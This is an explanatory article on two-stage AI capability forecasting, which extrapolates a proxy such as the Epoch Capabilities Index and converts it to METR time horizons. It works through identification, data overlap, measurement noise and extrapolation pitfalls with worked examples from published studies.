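# Two-stage forecasting: extrapolating a proxy and converting it through a fitted mapping when the data do not overlap

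## What a two-stage forecast is and how its data can fail to overlap

A two-stage forecast predicts one quantity by projecting another that is easier to extrapolate, then converting the result. A planner who wants to know a town's water use in 2040 can project its population and then estimate water use from that figure, using a relation fitted to past years. AI forecasters do the same when they project how much computation developers will use to train a model and convert that into a prediction of what the model will be able to do.

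The quantity one wants is the target, written Y, and the quantity one extrapolates in its place is the proxy, X. In the trend stage the forecaster extends X to a future date T, most often along a straight line or at a constant rate of growth. The second stage uses the mapping, a fitted relation g that converts a proxy value into a target value. Put together:

Y(T) = g(X(T))

Suppose X reached 60 in 2026 and rises by 10 points a year. Suppose also that Y, a length of time, was 32 minutes when X was 60 and has doubled with every 10-point rise in X. The trend stage puts X at 90 in 2029. That 30-point rise means three more doublings, so the forecast for Y is 256 minutes.

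To fit g directly, the forecaster needs shared cases, which are systems or dates with measurements of both X and Y. The fitted range is the span of X that those cases cover. Most problems with these forecasts arise because there are too few shared cases or because they cover the wrong values of X.

### The quantities AI forecasters work with

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. It grows exponentially, so forecasters nearly always take its logarithm; Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite a doubling about every nine months for large training runs. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. The two have risen together for years, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier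 attempt to do so, attributed more of the improvement to compute.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the percentage that a model gets right. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and its score no longer separates a good model from a better one. The climb from 0% to 100% is usually described by a logistic curve, the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z increases as the model's ability rises relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Raising z from 0 to 2 lifts the score from 50% to 88%, but raising it from 4 to 6 lifts the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

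A capability score gets round saturation by combining many benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit puts two models on one scale even if no benchmark covers both. It also assumes that one number can describe a model, which is false, as the authors readily admit: Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. Epoch AI, the research organisation where three of the five authors work, publishes an updated and rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 on it and GPT-5 at 150, by construction, and the scale has no maximum.

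METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best models of November 2026 have a horizon of about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to press coverage summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The estimates depend on the tasks used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains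 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A mapping fitted to one edition of the suite may therefore not hold for the next.

The term "time horizon" therefore does not fully specify what is being forecast. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the results of a conversion in current use, from ECI to time horizon at 80% success, with task lengths inside two AI companies. The converted figures are 33 times what he derives for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times what he derives for Google's. This is a serious objection to reading the forecast as a statement about everyday research, but a weaker objection to the two stages themselves. Both stages could be accurate for METR's tasks and the gap would remain, because those tasks have checkable answers and METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers. A specialist may be several times faster.

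### Why anyone adds a stage

A one-step forecast extrapolates the target directly, with no intermediate quantity. Pimpale and colleagues compared the two designs, and their equations make the difference easy to see. For a benchmark score y and a release date t, their one-step version is

y = σ(at + b)

In the two-step version they first fit a line for the proxy, X = ct + d, and then a logistic mapping, y = σ(eX + f). Substituting the line into the mapping gives

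y = σ(ect + ed + f)

This is again a logistic curve in t, with a = ec and b = ed + f, so the one-step method could have produced any curve that the two-stage method produces. The extra stage changes only which data determine a and b.

Forecasting through a proxy can be very useful if the proxy has a longer or fuller record than the target. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the proxy's trend line only to frontier models (the best at their date), but they fitted the mapping to every model they had, including weak ones. Their main forecasts used the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, as the proxy. They chose it because nearly every public frontier model had a rating, while most developers no longer disclosed training compute.

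Another reason to use a proxy is that the target may saturate. Elo ratings have no ceiling, although they are only meaningful relative to the pool of models that users voted on. With such a proxy, the trend stage can remain a straight line while a curved g describes the flattening of the target. Some proxies are also controlled by people whose plans can inform the forecast. Companies plan their compute years ahead, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from OpenAI's spending projections, which contain information that an extrapolation of past time horizons would not.

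A two-stage forecast assumes that the relation between proxy and target will hold for systems nobody has built yet. Pimpale and colleagues back-tested such forecasts on 38 models, predicting past results from still earlier data. Adding a stage reduced the error in three of the four combinations they tried. In the fourth, which went from compute through Elo to the benchmark, it raised the root-mean-square error from 0.119 for compute alone to 0.197, on a scale from 0 to 1.

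### What it means for a quantity to be identified

A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions fix it, so that unlimited data of the same kind would leave one answer. Two unknowns and one equation are enough to show how this fails. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Write a for the part that comes from more compute and b for the part that comes from better methods:

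a + b = 14

The pairs a = 4, b = 10 and a = 10, b = 4 both fit, and measuring the total more precisely would not help us choose between them. A different kind of observation would help, such as a year in which compute grew twice as fast, methods improved as before, and the total came to 20 points. Then 2a + b = 20, and subtraction gives a = 6 and b = 8. An assumption such as a = b would also produce a single answer, but that answer would be only as reliable as the assumption.

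Some failures of identification are harmless. The capability-score formula gives the same predicted scores if we double every slope and halve every capability and difficulty, or if we add a constant to all capabilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues therefore set the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. This amounts to choosing a unit and a zero point, like measuring height in metres above sea level. The split between a and b is a fact about the world, so we can't fix it by convention.

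### Three failures of overlap

The table lists six hypothetical models, one per year, with X in points and Y in minutes. The three columns differ in which measurements are available, and each cell shows only those values. In every column, the forecaster wants to predict Y for 2029.

| Model | Year | No shared cases | Forecast outside the fitted range | Different periods, new regime from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
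| A | 2021 | X = 10 | X = 10, Y = 1 | X = 10 |
| B | 2022 | Y = 2 | X = 20, Y = 2 | X = 20 |
| C | 2023 | X = 30 | X = 30, Y = 4 | X = 30 |
| D | 2024 | Y = 8 | X = 40, Y = 8 | Y = 8 |
| E | 2025 | X = 50 | X = 50, Y = 16 | Y = 32 |
| F | 2026 | Y = 32 | X = 60, Y = 32 | Y = 128 |

**No shared cases.** Both series cover the same years, but no model has both an X and a Y value. X rises by 10 points a year and Y doubles every year, so the ratio of slopes (the target's growth rate divided by the proxy's, each taken from its own time series) is one doubling per 10 points. The data still don't show which Y corresponds to which X. For example, the trend line puts B's missing X at 20, but B may come from a company that discloses nothing and is a year ahead of the others, in which case its X was 30. A model with X = 90 would have a Y of 256 minutes in the first case and 128 minutes in the second.

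Something close to this is common in practice. Ho and colleagues found that 20 of their 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's time-horizon data. METR warns on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure a newly released model late or not at all. Compute is now secret for most frontier models, so a mapping from compute to time horizon has few shared cases among the newest systems, where a forecaster would most want them.

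**A forecast outside the fitted range.** Here all six models have both values, and the mapping between X = 10 and X = 60 is beyond dispute, but the forecast requires a value at X = 90. If the doubling continues, Y is 256 minutes, but a curve that passes through all six points and bends after 60 fits just as well. The column contains no evidence about whether the relation keeps its shape beyond 60. Forecasters can end up outside the fitted range within months because the models improve. The data of Ho and colleagues stop in mid-November 2025, when the best ECI score was about 150, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. Ho and colleagues also convert an extrapolated capability score into a time horizon for 2028, which takes the mapping much further beyond their data.

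**The data can cover different periods, with a change of regime between them.** X covers 2021 to 2023, Y covers 2024 to 2026, and a new training method arrives in between. Y now doubles twice a year. X may have kept its old pace of 10 points a year, with a doubling of Y now needing only 5 points. Developers may instead have doubled X's pace to 20 points a year, with a doubling of Y still needing 10. Both accounts fit every number in the column. If companies plan for X to grow by 10 points a year after 2026, the first account gives 128 × 2⁶ = 8,192 minutes for 2029 and the second gives 128 × 2³ = 1,024. The forecaster has to decide whether what held before the break still holds after it, and no model from either period has both an X and a Y value.

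AI has had at least one such break. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024. The pace since then has been 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A separate analysis by Epoch AI estimates that the pace rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October. The breaks in the proxy and the target therefore fall in different months, and a forecaster who splits both series at the same month will mix data from before and after the break in one of them.

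There may have been another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the company's internal data. The evaluators found that Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and were confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If they are right, a mapping from compute to capability fitted on Anthropic's earlier models underestimates its later ones. Outsiders can't check this properly, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also points to the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

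### An early example from 2020

The two-stage design is older than any of these indices. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, asked how well scaled-up versions of the language model GPT-3 would do on existing benchmarks. He had eight models of different sizes. Plotting their accuracy against size would have understated the benefit of size, because OpenAI had trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens (pieces of words). That was far more text than the small models could use efficiently, and it raised their accuracy relative to the large models.

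He instead used cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, as the proxy. He fitted accuracy in 11 task categories against the logarithm of the loss, then used published scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to model size and data, to work out how much compute a lower loss would take. His trend stage therefore extrapolated over compute, and dates entered only through the future cost of compute. He said the whole forecast assumed that a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on little would be about equally good at the tasks if they predicted text equally well.

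All eight models were shared cases. The milestones he cared about lay far outside the fitted range, and he knew that it is hard to tell from noisy data where an S-curve will bend unless many points lie past the bend. He therefore drew both straight lines and logistic curves, expecting the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the curves, if anything, too pessimistic. For arithmetic and unscrambling words he extended only the logistic curves, because performance stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose sharply, a pattern that a straight line cannot fit.

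Finnveden tentatively concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing about $1 billion at 2020 prices, and more likely than not would require no more than five or six. In two later posts, he checked how well the extrapolations were holding up. Epoch AI applied the same design to two large benchmark collections, but held back the models with the lowest loss to test whether a curve fitted to the rest would have predicted their performance.

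## Building the forecast when some systems are measured on both scales

Forecasting is easiest when at least some systems have values for both the proxy and the target. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is a good example because Ho and colleagues published their formulas and most of the numbers behind them, so anyone can redo the calculation. Among other things, they forecast how long a task the best AI system of October 2028 would be able to do. Their proxy was the capability score and their target was METR's time horizon. Roughly 26 models had values for both.

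### Choosing a proxy

Training compute, release date and Elo rating were the obvious alternative proxies. A proxy has to cover enough systems and must not saturate, and its scale should stay consistent from year to year.

| Proxy | Coverage | Saturation | Stability of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Poor for recent frontier models, because developers rarely disclose it | None | Fixed unit, but the same compute buys more capability each year |
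| Release date | Complete | None | Fixed unit, but strong and weak models share dates |
| Elo rating | Good for public chat models that users vote on | No ceiling | Depends on the pool of rival models |
| Capability score | Any model with about four usable benchmark scores | None, as long as harder benchmarks keep arriving | Old values move with every refit |

Compute is attractive because capability scores rise roughly in a straight line with its logarithm, but that relationship changes over time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed similarly, but GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training compute. Compute is also hard to count because developers now train some models partly on the output of other models, and it isn't obvious whether to include the compute used to produce that output.

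We know nearly every model's release date, but mapping dates to time horizons is just a one-step forecast. Release dates also don't distinguish strong models from weak ones. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day in August 2025, and Epoch AI puts them at 150, 145.9 and 141.1 on the ECI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the 8.9-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano equals more than seven months of progress.

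Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo, but Ho and colleagues preferred a capability score that reuses published results, because an Elo rating requires people to vote on every new model. Elo also ranks only the models, whereas fitting the capability score also estimates how hard each benchmark is.

The main weakness of the capability score is that one new result can shift all the others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the September 2026 data. The difference equals three or four weeks of progress and is well inside the model's margin of error. Still, because scores shift between editions of the index, a mapping should be used with scores from the edition it was fitted to.

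In return, the forecaster gets a proxy built without using dates or compute. When the best models' scores rise in a nearly straight line over time, that trend is therefore a finding about the models rather than an assumption of the method.

### Constructing the score

The capability-score formula, σ(α(C − D)), has one unknown for each model (C) and two for each benchmark (D and α). With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, there are 255 unknowns to estimate from 1,324 scores. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares routine then takes a few seconds to adjust them all together, minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores plus a mild penalty on large values.

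The fit can compare models that never took the same test. For example, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. On the older one, model P scores 50% and model Q scores 73%. Since σ(0) = 0.50 and σ(1) = 0.73, Q is one unit more capable than P. On the newer benchmark, Q scores 27%, which is σ(−1), and a later model R scores 50%, so R is one unit more capable than Q and two units more capable than P.

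In practice nobody knows the newer benchmark's slope in advance, and estimating it requires a second model, besides Q, with scores on both benchmarks. Suppose model S scored 88% on the older benchmark. This is σ(2), so S is one unit above Q. If S scores 50% on the newer benchmark, one unit of capability has raised the score from σ(−1) to σ(0), and the slope is 1, as assumed. If S scores 73%, the same unit has raised the score from σ(−1) to σ(1), and the slope is 2. R is then only half a unit above Q, and R's lead over P shrinks from 2 units to 1.5.

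Each benchmark needs at least two models that other benchmarks have already placed on the scale, and more if the scores are noisy. If all the 2023 models took one set of benchmarks and all the 2025 models took a completely different set, we could shift or stretch the whole 2025 group on the scale without changing any predicted benchmark score. The software would still report a gap between the groups, but the penalty term would have produced it. This is why Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. When they relaxed the rule, most models' scores stayed much the same, but more models got implausibly high or low scores.

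Even with plenty of overlap, the scale needs a zero point and a unit. In the paper, fixing WinoGrande's two values sets both and leaves 253 unknowns. The ECI instead fixes two models' scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, those two therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Getting an anchor wrong changes every number on the scale. Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, which uses the same method and adds internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, points out that Anthropic at first assigned 130 to the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the earlier one. The later version scores 134.3 on Epoch AI's scale. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the 20 points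 between Anthropic's anchors covered only 15.7 points on Epoch AI's scale, so a model 10 points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale would have been 12.7 points above it on Anthropic's. Anthropic corrected the mistake in its next release.

A benchmark's slope determines the range over which it is informative. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the ECI scale, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models near 145, but it provides little information about models even moderately above or below that level.

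Raw percentages need rescaling before they go into the formula. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a rescaling that sets the score from random guessing to 0. On a four-option test, where guessing gets 25%, a raw 62.5% becomes 50%. For benchmarks with known errors, the rescaling also sets the highest attainable score to 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its lower tiers, so the highest attainable score was 57%, and a raw 28.5% becomes 50%.

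Cleaning can't help with a benchmark that almost no model can do yet, because nearly all its results sit on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where even a large change in its difficulty barely changes the predicted score. Ho and colleagues suspect that this makes their fit overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

Companies might also train their models to do well on particular tests, which would inflate the proxy. To check, Ho and colleagues fitted the scores separately on benchmarks that leading developers report in their own publications and on benchmarks that they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is two or three months of progress, though random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. So there may be some inflation, but this test doesn't establish it.

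### Fitting the trend

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line through the models that were the most capable known when they were released. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5 in its high-effort setting, at 2.65. Refitting the line 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks gave a median of 0.54, so the result doesn't depend on a handful of them.

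The slope depends on the starting date. The main fit uses data from 2023 onwards. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse earlier results, the slope fell to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. The two intervals barely overlap because each reflects only how well a line fits its own period, not the uncertainty from choosing that period. The longer series gives a forecast score of about 3.8 for October 2028, while the shorter one gives about 4.5. Under the paper's mapping, the corresponding time horizons differ by a factor of 13.

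A single straight line may also be the wrong shape for the trend. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend and estimated the bend's date from the data, which gave April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the bend and 0.689 after, an increase by a factor of 1.95. This fell just short of the factor of 2 they had set as the threshold for calling a change an acceleration.

The bend may not reflect a real acceleration. When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and more than half the time in noisy settings. Growth in METR's time horizons also appears to have sped up during 2024, which is some support for the bend. But the benchmarks changed at the same time as the models. More than half of those in the paper date from April 2024 or later, and the rest from November 2023 or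 earlier. If the new benchmarks are placed slightly differently on the scale from the old ones, that mismatch could explain part of the bend.

The forecaster still has to choose a slope. Using 0.689 units a year instead of 0.55 adds 0.42 units by October 2028 and makes the forecast horizon 4.7 times as long. Later data suggest a slope closer to 0.55. The 20 ECI points between the two anchor models correspond to about 0.84 of the paper's units, so Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for reasoning models, based on data up to September 2026, converts to about 0.59 units a year. The conversion is rough because the two scales come from different fits.

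The forecast concerns the best system of 2028, so the trend line should be fitted to the best systems of earlier years. A line fitted to all releases would describe how the average release improves, and it would bend downwards if companies began to publish more small, cheap models. The mapping relates capability scores to time horizons, and weak models are as useful as strong ones for fitting it. Pimpale and colleagues divided their data in the same way.

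Restricting the trend to frontier models leaves few data points. Epoch AI's current trend for reasoning models uses 13. Small errors also determine which models are included. GPT-5 Pro counts as a frontier model because its score of 150.3 is above GPT-5's 150, although its 90% interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5. Claude Opus 5 missed the frontier by 0.9 points, and its interval is nearly 6 points wide.

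A model is more likely to set a record if its score happened to come out high, so the frontier line probably sits a little too high. A constant excess wouldn't affect the slope, but the excess is probably larger for early models because their scores are noisier. GPT-4's interval spans 9 points, while that of o3, a reasoning model from 2025, spans only 3. This would make the slope slightly too low. However, more models now compete for each record, which increases the excess for later models and has the opposite effect on the slope.

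### Fitting the mapping

For the second stage Ho and colleagues took the models with a METR time horizon, chose about 60% of them at random, and fitted a straight line from capability score to the logarithm of the horizon. The result was

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to a horizon of about 4 minutes. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, has a score of 2.28, which converts to 46 minutes, and GPT-5's score converts to about 3 hours. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. This is close to the rule of thumb Epoch AI gave when it launched the index, which was one doubling for every 5 points.

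On the remaining 40% of the models, which were held out as a test, the predictions had an R² of 0.85. R² compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from guessing the average every time. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average.

Ho and colleagues also tried to predict time horizons from single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data to do this, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average would have. This is surprising because METR's tasks are largely about software.

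FrontierMath reached an R² of 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues are wary of the number. If the true R² across all possible models were 0.85, then by a standard approximation 95% of random samples of ten models would give values between about 0.5 and 0.96. If Ho and colleagues split these ten in the same 60:40 proportion, only four models were left for the test, and the range is wider still. The 0.97 is also one of 18 results, and even if all 18 benchmarks were equally good predictors, a few would look excellent by luck. Six of them beat the capability score's 0.85, and none of those six results used more than 13 models.

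The same caution applies to their own 0.85, which is based on about ten held-out models. Those models were chosen at random, so most fell between models used for the fit. A forecaster will use the line beyond its upper end, so holding out the newest models would have been a fairer test.

According to Epoch AI's list, METR's time horizons are now one of the 59 benchmarks that go into the ECI, so a mapping refitted today would use a proxy that includes the target. This makes the relation look tighter than it is. The effect is probably small for a model with thirty other results, but it could be considerable for a model with four.

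### How noise in the proxy flattens the slope

Capability scores are estimates, and errors in the proxy do more than scatter the points around the fitted line. They tilt it. Take four models whose true scores are 50, 50, 70 and 70, on a scale where the time horizon doubles every 10 points. Their horizons are 30, 30, 120 and 120 minutes. Now suppose that the measured scores are off by 5 points in one direction or the other:

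| Model | True score | Measured score | Horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| 3 | 70 | 65 | 120 |
| 4 | 70 | 75 | 120 |

An ordinary least-squares line through the measured scores rises by 0.08 doublings per point, although the true slope is 0.10. The errors have spread the points out sideways without changing their heights, so the line that fits best is shallower. In general,

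fitted slope = true slope × (variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

In this example, the true scores have a variance of 100 and the errors a variance of 25, so the fitted line's slope is 100/125 = 0.8 times the true slope when the horizon is on a log scale. Both lines pass through the middle of the data, at a score of 60 and a horizon of 60 minutes. At a score of 100, the true relation gives a horizon of 960 minutes, but the fitted line gives only 551.

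The shallow line is the right one for predicting the horizon of one more model from its own noisy score. A measured score of 75 is more likely to be too high than too low, and the flatter slope allows for that. But the input to a two-stage forecast is a point on a trend line, where the errors of individual models have largely averaged out, so the flatter slope makes the forecast too low. If we know the size of the errors, we can correct the fitted slope by dividing it by the ratio, which here gives 0.08/0.8 = 0.10.

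The correction is likely to be small for the ECI. Many of its 90% intervals extend about 3 points either side of the estimate, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the true scores of the models in the mapping have a standard deviation of 8, the ratio is 64/67.3, or 0.95. The effect of a 5% error in the slope still grows with the length of the extrapolation. Between GPT-5 and a score of 4.4, it would make the forecast horizon about 30% too short.

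Noise also lowers R². The consultant's post reports an R² above 0.99 between the logarithm of METR's horizon and Anthropic's version of the index, possibly because Anthropic can use internal benchmarks and so measures capability with less error. The consultant had to read the scores off a published chart, so the third digit of the R² may not be reliable.

### Composing the two stages for October 2028

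We can now put the trend into the mapping. If C₀ is the frontier score at the start and t is the number of years since then,

horizon = exp(3.69 × (C₀ + 0.55t) − 4.58)

The exponent grows by 3.69 × 0.55 = 2.03 a year, so the horizon grows by a factor of 7.6 each year and doubles every 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of 5 months in their main text and 4 in the footnote that shows the calculation. The footnote is correct for a slope of 0.55, since a doubling time of 5 months would require a slope of 0.45, the bottom of the interval.

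For October 2028, three years after the time of writing, the main text gives a score of around 4.4 and a time horizon of 17 weeks. These two figures don't match. A score of 4.4 converts to exp(11.656) minutes, which is about 115,000 minutes or 1,920 hours. That is 11.4 weeks of 168 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours.

This is partly because the paper gives several slightly different scores for 2028. The predicted score is the current best plus 1.65 units in the text, the current best plus 1.8 in the forecast chart, and 4.5 in an appendix.

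| Score in October 2028 | Where it comes from | Minutes | Weeks of 168 hours | Weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.30 | GPT-5 (2.65) plus 1.65 | 79,800 | 7.9 | 33 |
| 4.40 | Main text | 115,400 | 11.4 | 48 |
| 4.45 | GPT-5 (2.65) plus 1.8 | 138,800 | 13.8 | 58 |
| 4.50 | Appendix | 166,900 | 16.6 | 70 |

Only the last row comes close to 17 weeks, and only if a week is counted as 168 hours. The published forecast therefore almost certainly used a score of about 4.5 and calendar weeks.

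The difference between calendar weeks and working weeks matters more than the rounding. METR measures a task by the time a skilled person spends working on it, so seventeen calendar weeks, at 168 hours each, means 2,856 hours of work. That would take someone working 40 hours a week about 71 weeks. A reader who pictures a four-month project therefore underestimates the forecast by a factor of more than four. The same confusion arises when someone compares this figure with a horizon in working weeks, such as the one in the press coverage of METR's recent measurements.

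The table also shows how sensitive the result is to the first stage. Raising the score by 0.2, which looks negligible on the capability scale, doubles the horizon. Ho and colleagues call their projection naive and give it a wide interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### A score without a natural unit

A time horizon is measured in minutes and compute in operations, but a capability score has no unit. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a score of 3 means. They suggest thinking in terms of jumps between familiar models. For example, o1-mini is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4. This helps only people who have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and their impressions may depend on speed and price, which the score doesn't measure.

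Epoch AI says that the index's absolute values are meaningless but that differences between them can be compared. It says a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though other things we care about need not be linear in the index.

The scale's arbitrary zero and unit do not affect a two-stage forecast. If we convert the paper's scores to ECI points, at roughly 24 points per unit, the trend's slope is multiplied by that number and the mapping's slope is divided by it, so the forecast in minutes stays the same.

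The claim about equal differences is harder to defend, because the spacing of the scores comes from the logistic curve. On that curve, going from 50% to 75% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 takes 1.1 units, and going from 75% to 99% takes another 3.5. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes those two steps almost equal. It fitted the benchmark results about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. Since the benchmarks overlap and most models have results on several, both versions probably show the same broad course of progress. But we can't determine from the scores which spacing is right, and a straight trend on one scale may be slightly curved on the other.

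Two scales can rank every model in the same order and still give different forecasts when extrapolated. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 1, 2 and 3. Extending the straight line gives 4 for the fourth year. If another analyst squares the scores, the series becomes 1, 4 and 9. Repeating the last step of 5 gives 14, which is 3.74 on the original scale. With the mapping from the paper, that gap of 0.26 units changes the forecast horizon by a factor of 2.6.

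## Using the mapping outside the range where it was fitted

The October 2028 forecast applies a line that Ho and colleagues fitted to models scoring no more than about 2.65 to a capability score of about 4.4. The 1.75 units between those scores are extrapolation, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 are only 1.05 units apart. If the line's slope halved above 2.65, the forecast horizon would fall from 1,920 hours to 76. Both versions fit the existing models equally well, so a high R² on those models doesn't favor either.

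### Three curves through the same data

Suppose a benchmark's scores are about 1%, 2% and 4% at proxy values of 0, 1 and 2, and we want the score at 8. A logistic curve is a natural choice because a score can't exceed 100%. If we make the curve pass through 2% at a proxy value of 1, it becomes

score = σ(k(x − 1) − 3.89)

since σ(−3.89) = 0.02. Only the slope k is left to choose.

| Proxy value | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.9 |
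|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| 8 | 40% | 73% | 92% |

All three curves stay within 0.8 points of the data. The middle curve is closest, but a true score of 4% on a 1,000-question benchmark has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the other two are at most slightly more than one standard error away. Separating k = 0.5 from k = 0.7 by two standard errors at a proxy value of 2 would take about 3,200 questions.

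All the data come from the bottom of the S-curve, where z is well below zero and σ(z) is almost the same as e^z. We can therefore estimate how fast the score is growing, but the data contain almost no information about where the growth will slow down. An exponential that doubles with each one-point increase in the proxy passes through all three observations exactly, and it predicts a score of 256% at a proxy value of 8. One more observation at a proxy value of 4 would help far more than extra questions at 2, because the three curves are 15 percentage points apart there.

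### Ceilings the data don't reveal

Wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. With a ceiling L, the curve is

score = L × σ(k(x − 1) + c)

where c is whatever makes the curve pass through 2% at a proxy value of 1. Keeping k at 0.7 and changing only the ceiling gives:

| Ceiling | Score at 0 | Score at 2 | Score at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00% | 3.95% | 73% |
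| 80% | 1.01% | 3.93% | 62% |
| 50% | 1.01% | 3.87% | 42% |

The forecasts differ by 31 points, but the curves differ by less than a tenth of a point where we have data. At low scores the formula is close to L × e^c × e^(k(x − 1)), so halving the ceiling L and doubling e^c leaves the curve almost unchanged. If the shape is logistic, we could determine the ceiling with enough questions, but telling a 50% ceiling from a 100% one at a proxy value of 2 would take about a quarter of a million, even if we already knew k.

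It takes much less work to estimate the ceiling directly, by asking experts to check a sample of the questions. If they check 200 and find that 10% are faulty, the ceiling is about 90%, with a standard error of 2 points. The ceiling can be far below 100%, as in the first version of FrontierMath, where it was 57%.

### Predicting a large model's accuracy from small ones

Researchers have studied this kind of extrapolation most thoroughly for language models of different sizes. Developers want to predict a large model's score before paying to train it, and they usually do so with a two-stage forecast that uses loss as the proxy.

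*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes two early examples. For GPT-4, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The average followed a smooth trend, although performance on some problems got worse with scale before it got better. For Llama 3, Meta used two stages, first relating compute to the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer of a multiple-choice question, then fitting an S-curve from that probability to accuracy.

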